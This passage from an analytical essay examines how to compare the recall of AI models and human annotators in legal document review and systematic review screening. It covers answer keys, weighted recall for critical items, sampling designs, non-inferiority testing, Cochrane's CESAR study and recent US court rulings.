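Only oversight is plainly the annotator's mistake, but all three can lower measured human recall. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) report in *WhoSaidIt* that the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short sentences by what they imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a vegetarian. The original annotators had only brief definitions, and the company later wrote detailed rules. Against the new labels, the old ones had precision above 90 percent for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only about 50 percent.

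Some of those misses were oversights, such as failing to mark the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a vegetarian's remark. Other labels changed because the rules had changed. Old and new labels for the speaker's gender agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian but hardly better than chance in English and Chinese. Gao and colleagues attribute this split to differences in how annotators inferred gender, such as whether they relied on a mention of the speaker's partner. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such a sharp difference between languages.

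Another reason the 50 percent figure would be a poor human baseline is that the relabelled sample deliberately included about twice as many sentences on which a model and the old labels disagreed as sentences on which they agreed. A model given the new rules would also have an advantage over people who never saw them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 86 percent for identifying meat-eaters when its prompt contained the detailed rules, and 52 percent when it contained only the short definition and one example.

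Duolingo's annotators made their own judgments before seeing a model's output, which guards against anchoring. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, took a similar precaution in rechecking four existing text datasets. When a group of language models disagreed with an item's original label, two experts relabelled the item without seeing that label or the models' answer. They found errors in 6 to 21 percent of the labels, and correcting them raised the models' measured performance by up to 15 percent.

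When the models disagreed with the key, the experts sided with the models about 62 percent of the time in a dialogue dataset, but only 28 percent of the time in a dataset of paraphrases. This was still a discrepant analysis, so the corrected scores are probably somewhat too high.

### Answers that don't come from annotators

Some tests use an answer key that doesn't come from human labels. In an early example, *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) used 500 tweets that US senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election. GPT-4 had to guess whether each tweet's author was a Democrat or a Republican, and the answer key was each senator's actual party. GPT-4 was more accurate than two political scientists, every individual crowd worker and the crowd workers' combined answers.

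The main advantage of this design is that the correct answer doesn't depend on a majority vote of annotators, so anyone who notices something most people miss gets credit for it. The annotator who knew the code words in the previous section's example would no longer have the lowest score. People and the model could still make the same errors, but those errors would now count against both.

The design also changes the question, because a senator's party is a fact about the author that the tweet may not reveal. Törnberg mentions a tweet mourning a friend's death, which would be nearly impossible to classify. The best achievable score is therefore below 100 percent by an unknown amount. GPT-4 might also have recognised some tweets from its training data, and a remembered answer would count as correct.

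Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, show that checking labels against outside facts can reward the wrong behaviour. They wrote short texts about ordinary people and gave some of those people celebrities' names. When a text said nothing about the person's job, the right label was "cannot determine", because the instructions were to use only the text. GPT-5.6 Luna still gave the celebrity's real occupation 17 percentage points more often when the text used the celebrity's name than when it used an invented one. Of the labels it filled in from memory, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so a check against outside facts would have passed nearly all of them. Wang and Song call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid".

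None of the three models tested relied on memorized information when the text contradicted it, so a test that included only contradictions would have missed the problem. In a legal review, a model might similarly flag an e-mail because its training data covered a famous scandal at the company. That could raise its recall on a public archive such as Enron's, but not on the files of an unknown firm.

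Wang and Song knew the right labels because they had written the texts. Researchers can use a similar approach in document review by planting relevant documents in a collection and counting how many of them the annotators and the model each find. Planted documents that every annotator misses still count in the recall calculation.

Planted documents measure recall only for the kinds of document that someone thought to plant. Beck and colleagues' reviewers, for example, would have scored 82 percent on a test made up of misspelled figures and 31 percent on one made up of rule errors. Planted documents may also be too clear-cut. In Haman's benchmark of synthetic posts, for instance, requiring three models to agree tended to remove the borderline posts that people find hardest to classify. Planting also can't measure precision unless the testers know that the rest of the collection is irrelevant,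 because a flagged document that nobody planted may be relevant.

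## Whether the missed items are the ones that matter

Recall counts every relevant document equally, so a model can find more of the relevant documents than people do and still miss more of the critical ones, even if the answer key is perfect.

Suppose 100 documents in a lawsuit are relevant and 10 of these are critical. A model finds 88 of the 100, including 4 critical ones. Human reviewers find 70, including 9 critical ones.

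| | Model | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical documents found, of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Routine documents found, of 90 | 84 | 61 |
| Recall | 88% | 70% |
| Recall on critical items | 40% | 90% |
| Weighted recall, critical documents count 3 times | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Weighted recall, critical documents count 5 times | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Weighted recall, critical documents count 10 times | 65.3% | 79.5% |

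Weighted recall counts each critical document as k routine ones, where k is the cost of missing a critical document divided by the cost of missing a routine one:

Weighted recall = (routine found + k × critical found) / (all routine + k × all critical)

Which reviewer does better depends on k, the cost of missing a critical document divided by the cost of missing a routine one. The model misses five more critical documents than the people do but 23 fewer routine ones, so their misses cost the same when k is 23/5, or 4.6. If the lawyers expect a missed routine document to cost $1,000 and a missed critical one $10,000, the model's misses would cost $66,000 and the people's $39,000. If a missed critical document cost only $3,000, the model's misses would cost $24,000 and the people's $32,000.

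This calculation also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each missed item, which may not be true. If missing a single document can lose the case, the annotators' 90 percent recall on critical items isn't good enough either, and the number of critical items missed is more informative than any percentage.

### Recall by severity in practice

A model's recall can be higher on the items that matter most. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 play ten reviewers for 20 computer architecture papers and measured how many of the human reviewers' concerns it also raised. The model raised 96 percent of the major concerns, 86 percent of the moderate ones and 41 percent of the minor ones. Giving the three levels weights of 3, 2 and 1 increased average recall only from 85 to 88 percent. The weighted figure hides most of the difference between major and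 minor concerns, so separate figures for each level are more useful.

The 96 percent is probably too high, because the model made an average of 94 comments per paper, partial matches counted as hits, and the same model decided what matched. It raised all of the major concerns about 17 of the 20 papers, but only half of those about one paper. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026) also found that AI reviewers had higher recall on decisive concerns than on concerns overall, under three different rules for matching comments.

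Neither result compares the AI with a human reviewer. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for errors in English-to-Russian translations, using errors marked by two professional linguists as the answer key. A third linguist found 46.8 percent of all the errors and 65.3 percent of the severe ones. A system that combined three models found 60.3 percent of all the errors and 82.0 percent of the severe ones, with slightly higher precision. Its lead in percentage points was larger on the severe errors, but the researchers had compared possible designs on the same translations, which may have inflated the final system's scores.

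*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation of Initial Senior Physician Ward* compared hospital records written by physicians and by two models. Average scores for potential harm were low for all three, but 8 of DeepSeek's 256 records and 5 of ChatGPT's had high scores, compared with 2 of the physicians'. Writing records is a different task from classifying documents, and these counts are small, but the results show how a low average can hide the errors most likely to hurt someone.

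### What people find and the model misses

A model with higher recall than people can still miss items that they find. In the Redgrave study, aiR had 88 percent recall and the lawyers had 64 percent. For every 100 relevant documents, aiR missed 12, and the lawyers could have found all, some or none of those 12. aiR's recall on human-found items, the share of the lawyers' relevant documents that it also found, could therefore be anywhere from 81 percent (52 out of 64) to 100 percent.

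An overlap table, which sorts the relevant documents by who found them, answers the question. Redgrave's headline figures don't include one, but Cormack and Grossman calculated that recall was 59.5 percent when a document counted as found only if both aiR and the lawyers had flagged it. That figure is enough to estimate the table for the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample.

| | Lawyers found | Lawyers missed | Total |
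|---|---|---|---|
| aiR found | about 43 | about 21 | 64 |
| aiR missed | about 4 | about 5 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 26 | 73 |

aiR found about 43 of the lawyers' 47 relevant documents, so its recall on human-found items was about 91 percent. Together, aiR and the lawyers found about 68 of the 73, or 93 percent. The gain from combining them, compared with using aiR alone, was therefore about five percentage points. Keeping everything that either flagged could also raise the number of false alarms in the sample from about 160 to as many as 233.

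Whether that gain is worth the extra reading depends on the four or so documents that only the lawyers found. If one of them was critical, aiR alone would have led to the wrong decision despite its much higher recall. The overlap table shows how many there are, but someone has to read them to judge their importance. In the invented lawsuit, the people found nine critical documents and the model found four, so the model missed at least five of those nine.

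Combining models can help for the same reason. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in scientific papers and asked six models to find them. The best model caught 71.6 percent, and the six together caught 83.3 percent. These figures don't account for the work of checking six sets of comments. When the researchers released their review tool to the public, users complained most often about false alarms and nitpicks.

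A second reader may be more useful for some documents than for others. In *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening*, screening lost 8.6 percent of the eligible studies on average when one person could reject any record, but 1.2 percent when that person could reject only records that failed at least two criteria. A team could therefore reserve the second reader, whether a person or a model, for records with only one reason for exclusion.

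### When missing a record does no harm

Low agreement with people can also make a model look worse than it is. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model to screen*, tested GPT-4o on the living (regularly updated) review of anhedonia treatments mentioned earlier. The table compares GPT-4o's choices with the records people selected for full-text reading and with the studies they finally included.

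| | Passed on by people | Kept by GPT-4o | Finally included | Kept by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 290 | 265 (91%) | 60 | 60 |
| First update | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 | 1 |
| Second update | 12 | 7 (58%) | 2 | 2 |

The 58 percent is less alarming than it looks because it comes from five records that people read in full and then rejected. Across all three rounds, GPT-4o dropped 30 records that people had kept, and none of them ended up in the review.

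The perfect score on included studies doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have missed eligible studies that people also missed. In a separate check, the researchers ran 73 included records through GPT-4o ten times each, and it wrongly rejected one record in one run.

Missing an included study may not change a review's conclusion. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery*, used three models to screen papers for six reviews of lung surgery. The models missed 16 of the 113 papers people included, and their recall on individual reviews ranged from 69 to 100 percent. When the researchers recalculated the results of the five reviews with missing papers, the overall conclusions stayed much the same. The recalculation excluded papers the models had wrongly included, so it shows only the effect of missed papers.

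Kusa, Zuccon and colleagues measured the effect of missing publications on a larger scale in *Outcome-based Evaluation of Systematic Review Automation* (2023). They took 32 Cochrane reviews with a total of 824 outcomes, where an outcome is a combined result such as a treatment's effect on pain. They removed publications at random and recalculated every outcome. Removing one publication from each review left an average recall of 92 percent and changed about 5 percent of the outcomes. Removing five left an average recall of 63 percent and changed 24 percent of the outcomes.

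Most outcomes therefore stayed the same despite a large loss of recall. Many of the others may have changed only slightly, because the researchers counted almost any numerical difference as a change. But about 80 of the 200 outcomes that changed after five removals had no studies left to calculate a result from. Half of the original outcomes relied on only one or two studies, and missing one of these can affect the result far more than missing one of twenty.

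The number of missing documents can also overstate how much information is lost. Some studies appear in several publications, so removing one publication from each review left 97 percent of the studies but only 92 percent of the publications. In a lawsuit, missing one of three copies of an e-mail does little harm, but missing all three could decide the case. It is therefore sometimes better to count critical facts or groups of documents than individual documents.

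The usual measures of screening performance don't capture these differences well. When Kusa and colleagues ranked automated systems by how much their selections changed the reviews' outcomes, only the best system kept the rank it had under a standard measure of search quality.

### When extra studies change the result

otto-SR, which had outscored human researchers at reproducing published screening decisions, offers evidence that additional studies can matter. In a later phase reported in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers used it to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 citations. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original authors' 64. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

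otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review, but that doesn't mean it missed none. The middle half of the reviews ranged from 0 to 0.25 wrong exclusions. If the researchers calculated that range in the usual way, nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one each. The median doesn't show whether those studies were important.

The changed results also aren't due to the model's screening alone. Two people checked every discrepancy and verified the system's output before it went into the new analyses. Some of the additional studies may have appeared after the original searches, and differences in the extracted data could also have affected the results. A result can also gain or lose statistical significance when the estimated effect has barely changed. Even so, a change in three of 12 reviews is much better evidence of practical value than a few extra points of recall.

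### Are hard cases only noisy ones?

A model's misses are less worrying if they fall on documents whose labels are unreliable. Annotators sometimes disagree because a document is ambiguous or the rules are unclear, rather than because someone overlooked something. In those cases, a model that departs from the majority label may not have made a mistake.

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) reports a pattern that fits this view. The researchers had five people rate each of thousands of possible replies in a conversation, and compared the most common rating with a language model's.

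| Human agreement | Yes/no judge matched the leading rating | Five-point judge matched the leading rating |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five people | 75.5% | 34% |
| Three or four of five | 80% | 38% |
| All five | 93% | 63% |

The model judges did better where people agreed, partly because the most common human rating means little when three of the five people chose other ratings. But the five-point judge still differed from the human rating on 37 percent of the unanimous replies, where human disagreement can't explain the difference.

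*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance by an AI systematic* compared an AI tool with human reviewers in screening 160 abstracts. Both kept 107 and both rejected 24. The tool rejected 12 that the reviewers kept, and kept 17 that they rejected. The reviewers had initially disagreed with each other on 22 of the abstracts. The tool differed from the final human decision on 6 of those (27 percent) and on 23 of the other 138 (17 percent).

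Disputed abstracts may therefore be somewhat harder for the tool, though the difference could be chance. But the annotators had agreed from the start on almost four fifths of the abstracts where the tool departed from the human decision. Some of those decisions could still be wrong, since two people can make the same mistake, but treating the tool's misses as noise would dismiss many that were probably real errors.

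Tests with planted errors avoid this uncertainty because the researchers know the right answer. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) altered citations in legal documents and asked models to find the wrong ones. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. They missed more of the citations that named the right case but pointed to the wrong page, with recall between 36.5 and 60.6 percent on court opinions and between 51.5 and 82.7 percent on lawyers' briefs.

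Omissions are hard for both models and physicians to notice. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) removed facts from clinical notes, and its best model set-ups detected only 25 to 37 percent of the omissions without seeing the source document. It cites an earlier study in which physicians, also without the source, caught about a quarter to a third. An omission can be important even when it is hard to spot, for example when the missing fact is a drug allergy.

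People also miss eligible studies for reasons unrelated to noisy labels. *Characteristics of studies falsely excluded during single-reviewer abstract screening* (Affengruber, Emprechtinger and colleagues, 2026) analysed 924 human decisions on 73 studies and found that reviewers wrongly rejected 18.4 percent of abstracts that gave too little information about the study, compared with 6.0 percent of those that gave enough. An earlier review, *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*, also identified uninformative abstracts as a cause, along with publication in a language other than English.

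Homiar and colleagues found that GPT-4o struggled most with very short abstracts, especially those under 20 words. People and models may therefore miss some of the same studies, and combining the two would help least with those studies. A study with a poorly written abstract can still be important, and it could be the only one that measured a particular outcome.

### Naming the critical items first

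Anyone who chooses the critical items after seeing the results can make either the model or the people look better. In the invented lawsuit, the model missed 12 relevant documents and the people missed 30. Someone could choose ten of the model's misses as the critical documents and report that the model had zero recall on them, or do the same with ten of the people's misses. They could do this without lying about any document, because most relevant documents matter in some way and a lawyer could find reasons to call many of them critical.

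Weights can also be chosen to favor a particular result. A researcher who knows that the reviewers score equally at a weight of 4.6 can defend a weight of 4 or 5, whichever gives the result they prefer. This is harder if they state the weight in advance and show how the result changes under other reasonable weights.

Kusa and colleagues point out that critical items are hard to name in advance, because a study's influence on a review becomes known only when the review is finished. But researchers could still decide in advance to call a study critical if removing it reverses an outcome or leaves too little data to calculate one. They can then apply this rule to the finished review before anyone sees which studies the model or the human annotators missed. In a lawsuit, a senior lawyer could mark the critical documents without seeing which ones the model or the annotators selected.

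### What zero misses can prove

Critical items are usually rare, so even a perfect score on them leaves the true miss rate uncertain. Suppose a model finds all 30 critical documents in a test. If its true miss rate were m, the chance of this would be (1 − m)³⁰. That chance is still 5 percent when m is 9.5 percent, so the test can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that the model misses nearly one critical document in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of critical documents tested gives a quick approximation of this upper limit, here 10 percent.

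| Items tested with no misses | Highest miss rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 63 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Some published perfect scores are near the top of this table. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports that a pair of AI judges had 100 percent sensitivity to severe errors in a pilot of 100 responses. The published rates imply that a human expert rated only eight of those responses as severe, or two under either stricter definition. The judges also flagged many responses that the expert didn't consider severe.

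In one of Dai and colleagues' lung surgery reviews, the models found all 11 included papers. The researchers reported a 95 percent interval for recall of 72 to 100 percent, which allows a miss rate of up to 28 percent. That is slightly higher than the table's figure because their interval is two-sided. GPT-4o found all 63 included studies in the living review, which is better evidence but still allows a miss rate of nearly 5 percent.

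These limits apply to the model's recall on other documents of the same kind. If the 30 documents were all the critical ones in a collection, the model's recall on them was exactly 100 percent. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but thirty e-mails from the same conversation may test little more than whether the model understood that conversation.

Comparing a model with people on critical items is even harder. Suppose the model finds all 30 and the people find 27. They differ on only three documents, and if the two were equally good, all three would favor the same side a quarter of the time.

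## Designing a comparison that supports its claim

Researchers need to choose a test's baseline, cutoff and critical items before they see the results, because they can't choose them fairly afterward. They need to start by identifying the decision that the test will inform.

### Take the baseline from the decision

The right baseline is what an organisation would rely on if it didn't use the model.

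| Decision | Baseline | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the people who do the work now | The complete current workflow | The organisation would lose whatever that workflow finds |
| Add reading capacity | A typical annotator | The alternative is to hire one more ordinary reader |
| Rely on the model where one miss could be disastrous | The best available expert, or double review | Nobody would give this work to an average reader alone |
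| Use the model where each miss has a known cost | A fixed bar calculated from that cost | The acceptable loss doesn't depend on how much people find |

The current workflow includes second readings and quality checks, so beating one reader isn't enough if two people now do the work. A model that reads documents that would otherwise go unread may be useful even if it has lower recall than a typical annotator.

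To calculate a fixed bar, suppose there are R relevant documents, each miss costs c, and the organisation can accept a total loss of L:

Lowest acceptable recall = 1 − L / (R × c)

With 1,000 relevant documents, a cost of $500 per miss and an acceptable loss of $50,000, the organisation can accept 100 misses, so the model needs 90 percent recall. If a miss costs $167, the required recall falls to 70 percent. This calculation assumes every miss costs the same, so critical documents need a separate recall requirement.

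A 70 percent baseline is defensible if a calculation like this supports it, or if the current workflow found about 70 percent of the relevant items in the same collection, measured against the same answer key.

A baseline of 70 percent recall is too low for a model that would replace two medical screeners. In the trial with 280 volunteers, pairs of readers found 97.5 percent of the eligible studies. In a review with 60 eligible studies, such a pair would miss one or two, while a model that just met the baseline would miss 18. The baseline can also be too high. The lawyers in the opioid review found 64 percent of the relevant documents, so a model with 68 percent recall and the same precision would have improved on their work but fallen short of the baseline.

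### Give both sides the same task

The annotators and the model should classify the same random sample of documents, with relevant ones as rare as they are in real work. Adding relevant documents would raise precision and might keep the annotators more alert than usual.

The model and the human annotators need the same instructions. Researchers usually revise a prompt after seeing the model's mistakes on pilot documents, which gives the model an advantage unless the annotators receive the same clarifications.

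The information that the lawyers and the model should each have depends on the claim being tested. If the lawyers can open attachments and the model can't, the test measures access to information as well as judgment. Giving both the same material shows which classifies it better, while giving each what it would have in practice shows which workflow is better.

Human annotators need enough time, suitable tools and a reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* compares providing these to prompting a model well, because people will score below their ability without them. The paper addresses tests of dangerous capabilities, where a low human baseline exaggerates the risk from a model. In document review, a low baseline would exaggerate the model's advantage.

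### Match the operating points before the test

Researchers can run a pilot on separate documents to see how readily the model and the annotators flag them. They can then adjust the model's cutoff until the model has the same precision as the annotators or flags the same number of documents. They should keep that cutoff for the main test, because choosing one afterwards would let them pick the most flattering comparison.

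Comparing recall at equal volume is simpler than comparing it at equal precision. If the model and the annotators flag the same number of documents, the next stage involves the same amount of reading, and the side with higher recall must also have higher precision. At equal precision, the same share of each side's flagged documents is relevant, but one side can flag more documents than the other.

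Without this step, very high recall can mean little. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports recall of at least 99 percent for full-text screening, but specificity of only 6 to 22 percent. The researchers had tuned the AI for high recall. Its accuracy was still 75 to 93 percent, which is possible only if at least two thirds of the studies were eligible.

The prompt and the exact version of the model also have to stay the same. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers to consider validating again if the prompt or the model changes, or if the document collection changes substantially.

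### Label a sample from every cell

The people who make the answer key shouldn't write the prompt or be among the annotators compared with the model. Each of them should first label every document without seeing anyone else's decisions.

The researchers don't need to label the whole batch. Once the model and the annotators have finished, each document falls into one of four cells: flagged by both, by only the model, by only the annotators, or by neither. They can draw a random sample from each cell and weight each sampled document by the number of documents in its cell divided by the number sampled from that cell.

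In an invented test, a model and a team of contract lawyers both review 20,000 documents.

| | Both flagged | Only the model flagged | Only the lawyers flagged | Neither flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,200 | 900 | 600 | 17,300 |
| Sampled | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,730 |
| Weight | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Relevant in the sample | 288 | 80 | 45 | 12 |
| Estimated relevant in the cell | 864 | 240 | 90 | 120 |

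The batch contains an estimated 1,314 relevant documents. The model found 1,104 of them (84.0 percent) and the lawyers found 954 (72.6 percent). Precision was about 53 percent for both.

Researchers who left out the weights would report recall of 86.6 percent for the model and 78.4 percent for the lawyers. Checking only the disagreements would be worse, because it would count every agreement as correct and give recall of 94 percent for the model and 84 percent for the lawyers.

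The last cell takes the most work to sample and contains few relevant documents. Leaving it out would raise the model's estimated recall to 92.5 percent, but the model would still have found 16 percent more relevant documents than the lawyers, regardless of how many both missed. A team that only needs to know which side finds more can sample this cell lightly, but a team that must reach a fixed level of recall can't.

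The people who make the answer key should also mark critical items as they label, using a rule agreed before the test. Researchers can then report recall on those items separately.

### How many documents the test needs

The margin of error for recall depends on the number of relevant documents in the sample:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here n is the number of relevant documents, p is the expected recall and m is the margin of error at 95 percent confidence. If the expected recall is 80 percent and the margin of error is 5 points, n is 246. If 7.3 percent of the documents are relevant, as in the opioid sample, the researchers need to label about 3,400 random documents to find that many relevant ones. At 1 percent prevalence, they need to label 24,600.

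Lawyers often cite 385 documents as a large enough sample for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that, for recall, the sample must contain 385 relevant documents. The number comes from the sample-size formula with an assumed proportion of 50 percent, which gives the largest sample size.

When prevalence is below 10 percent, one recommendation is to sample 1,000 to 3,000 documents or more. A sample of 1,000 is too small to estimate recall with a 5-point margin of error. Even at 10 percent prevalence, it would include only about 100 relevant documents, and the margin around 80 percent recall would be about 8 points.

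In one example, an estimated 2 percent of 500,000 documents are relevant. Lawyers check 1,500 of the documents that the review set aside as not relevant and find ten relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67 percent, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. Even this range is too narrow, because the calculation treats the estimated prevalence as exact.

Sampling by cell helps most when the aim is to compare two reviewers. In the invented test, 2,730 labels sampled this way give a margin of error of 4.0 points for the difference in recall. A simple random sample of the same size would give a margin of 7.1 points, and it would take about 8,900 random documents to reach 4.0. For the model's own recall, sampling by cell reduces the margin only from 5.4 points to 4.7.

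### Better, or only no worse

When both sides have read the same documents, McNemar's test can show whether chance explains the difference in their recall. It uses only the relevant documents that one side found and the other missed. In the opioid sample, aiR alone found about 21 and the lawyers alone found about four. If their recall were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tests.

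The ordinary version of the test doesn't work for a weighted sample. In the invented example, it would compare 80 documents with 45, although the weighted estimates are 240 and 90. Researchers can instead calculate an interval for the weighted difference. In the example, the model leads by 11.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 7.5 to 15.4.

A comparison supports a claim of superiority if the whole interval for the difference in recall, model minus people, is above zero. A non-inferiority claim is weaker, and requires only that the model's recall isn't lower than the people's by more than a margin chosen in advance. Suppose a model's recall is one point lower than the people's, with an interval from 6 points lower to 4 points higher. The model is non-inferior if the margin is 10 points, but the test is inconclusive if the margin is 5.

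A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough for either claim, since a very small test will rarely find a difference. The margin has to be a loss of recall that the organisation can accept. With a baseline of 70 percent and a margin of 10 points, a model with 62 percent recall could pass a large test. If each new model then had to be non-inferior only to the previous one, these losses could accumulate.

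The table shows how much work different claims require. The last three rows give an 80 percent chance of success. The superiority example assumes that 25 percent of the relevant documents are found by one side but not the other. The non-inferiority example assumes that this share is 20 percent and that both sides have the same true recall.

| Aim | Relevant documents needed | Random documents at 7.3% prevalence | Random documents at 1% prevalence |
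|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 80% recall to within 5 points | 246 | 3,400 | 24,600 |
| Detect a true lead of 10 points | 194 | 2,700 | 19,400 |
| Show non-inferiority within 10 points | 157 | 2,200 | 15,700 |
| Show non-inferiority within 5 points | 628 | 8,600 | 62,800 |

Halving the non-inferiority margin requires four times as many documents. Testing the people and the model on the same documents takes fewer labels than testing them on separate sets. With separate sets, detecting a difference between 80 and 70 percent recall would take about 290 relevant documents in each set.

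Medical researchers have tested for non-inferiority in a much larger comparison with human readers. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two people. The rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 cancers.

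The AI-supported method was non-inferior, and chance could explain its slightly lower rate. Later diagnoses determined the result, so it didn't depend on the screening readers' labels. Document reviewers seldom have such an outcome to check against, although a lawsuit may eventually reveal some of the documents they missed.

### Cochrane's platform study

Cochrane is applying several of these principles in a study called CESAR. *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which is adapted from drug trials. The study compares several AI tools with one shared human control group, and the researchers can add or drop tools after interim analyses without restarting the study. In the control group, two trained researchers independently screen abstracts and full texts and extract data. This is the right baseline for testing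 whether a tool can replace Cochrane's usual workflow.

Gartlehner's *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* compares human-only, semi-automated and fully automated work in 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Because the updates are still in progress, the models can't have memorized their new eligibility decisions. The researchers will run the fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see how much recall varies. They will also grade errors by severity and measure how the errors affect the reviews' results, which is a way to report critical mistakes separately.

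Cochrane selected two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, from 48 submissions for a study and expected results in the latter part of 2026. In September, Cochrane (2026) still listed the study as ongoing, with no results. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, explain why reviewers need such results, citing a 2022 survey in which 89 percent of respondents had used automation tools but often abandoned them, mainly because they didn't know enough about how well the tools worked.

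Cochrane set the performance criteria in advance. The researchers stop testing a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80 percent, or if the upper end of its 95 percent interval is below 95 percent. They based these limits on a survey of what users expect. Gartlehner calls the second limit a non-inferiority margin, but it is a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on how well the human control group performs.

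Passing an interim analysis is also weak evidence of high recall. A tool that found 27 of 30 eligible studies would continue, because the upper limit of its interval would be about 97 percent. A tool that found 270 of 300 has the same measured recall but would have to stop, because its upper limit would be about 93 percent. This rule is reasonable for deciding which tools to keep testing, but it doesn't show that the remaining tools find 95 percent of the studies.

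The same limits might also have stopped human reviewers. The pairs in Cao and colleagues' rescreening test averaged 75.1 percent after full-text screening. If the control group did no better, a tool that matched it would fail the 80 percent limit. Abstract screening has no minimum specificity, so a tool that kept every record wouldn't breach either limit. The researchers plan to report precision, the share of records kept and the time taken, which would show whether a tool was doing this.

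The final comparison will also depend on who decides which studies are eligible, since it wouldn't be fair to score the control group against its own decisions. Gartlehner describes the statistical analysis as exploratory and descriptive, so the study may be better suited to identifying promising tools than to proving that they perform as well as people.

Financial ties are another reason to publish the full counts. RTI International, where Gartlehner also works, invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though he reports no personal relationship with either toolmaker.

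### Validation within a review

Review authors don't have to wait for CESAR's results before using AI. Flemyng and colleagues published a joint position statement in November 2025 for Cochrane and three other organisations that produce evidence reviews. It lets authors use AI if they can show that the tool won't undermine the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the work and have to maintain human oversight.

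Review authors also need to justify using the tool in their particular review. Evidence from a similar review may be enough, but authors who are unsure may need to run a pilot on their own material. The statement sets no minimum recall, but it includes a template for recording the tool's version and purpose, how the authors validated it, and its known limitations.

Guidance from March 2026, which Cochrane recommends to its authors, allows them to use AI for tasks in the category "requires validation within the review" if they test it in that review and find that it performs adequately, for example comparably to humans. The example does not specify whether the human baseline is one reader or the usual pair.

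### What US courts have required

US courts have accepted software in document review for more than a decade, but they haven't set a general recall target. Federal rules require a reasonable search that is proportional to the needs of the case. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2024 order in litigation against Uber in which the court required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to specify a percentage for either.

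*When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of the first rulings on generative AI as the reviewer. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, LinkedIn used aiR to make final decisions on relevance while people checked samples of documents from each category. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates and other measures. On June 30, 2026, the court refused because LinkedIn had met the disclosure terms the parties negotiated and the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency.

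This makes it harder for the other side to show a deficiency, since elusion estimates might be the best evidence of one. The ruling also doesn't show that aiR found as much as lawyers would have. The court was deciding what LinkedIn had to disclose, and it had no comparison with human reviewers to consider.

LinkedIn had also used 25 search terms to narrow the collection before aiR reviewed it, and the court allowed this. Such filtering can save a lot of money, but like the software cutoff in Keeling and colleagues' legal project, it can remove relevant documents. Recall measured only on the remaining documents doesn't account for the ones removed.

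Two days later, in a case between the Federal Trade Commission and Uber, a court in the same district ordered more disclosure. Uber had to provide a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant. The sample could show whether the reviewers had taught the software too narrow a definition of relevance, but it wouldn't measure how many relevant documents the software had missed.

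Berman and colleagues advise companies to check samples of the AI's decisions even if they don't expect to disclose the results. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend writing a plan before the review, testing the prompt on a random sample before the model reads everything, and testing again at the end. The final test matters because lawyers may have changed some of the model's decisions. These checks can show whether a review met its target, but a claim that the model beat people also requires a comparison with human reviewers.

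### What researchers report about the people

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a report can earn partial or full credit for each item. To earn full credit for a human baseline, it has to give the margin of error and describe how the researchers motivated the participants and how long a typical question took. A report without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. These rules cover only reporting, so a fully documented baseline can still be the wrong one for the decision.

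Many studies leave out details that readers need to judge the human labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 language-technology papers published between 2018 and 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks reporting it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
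| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

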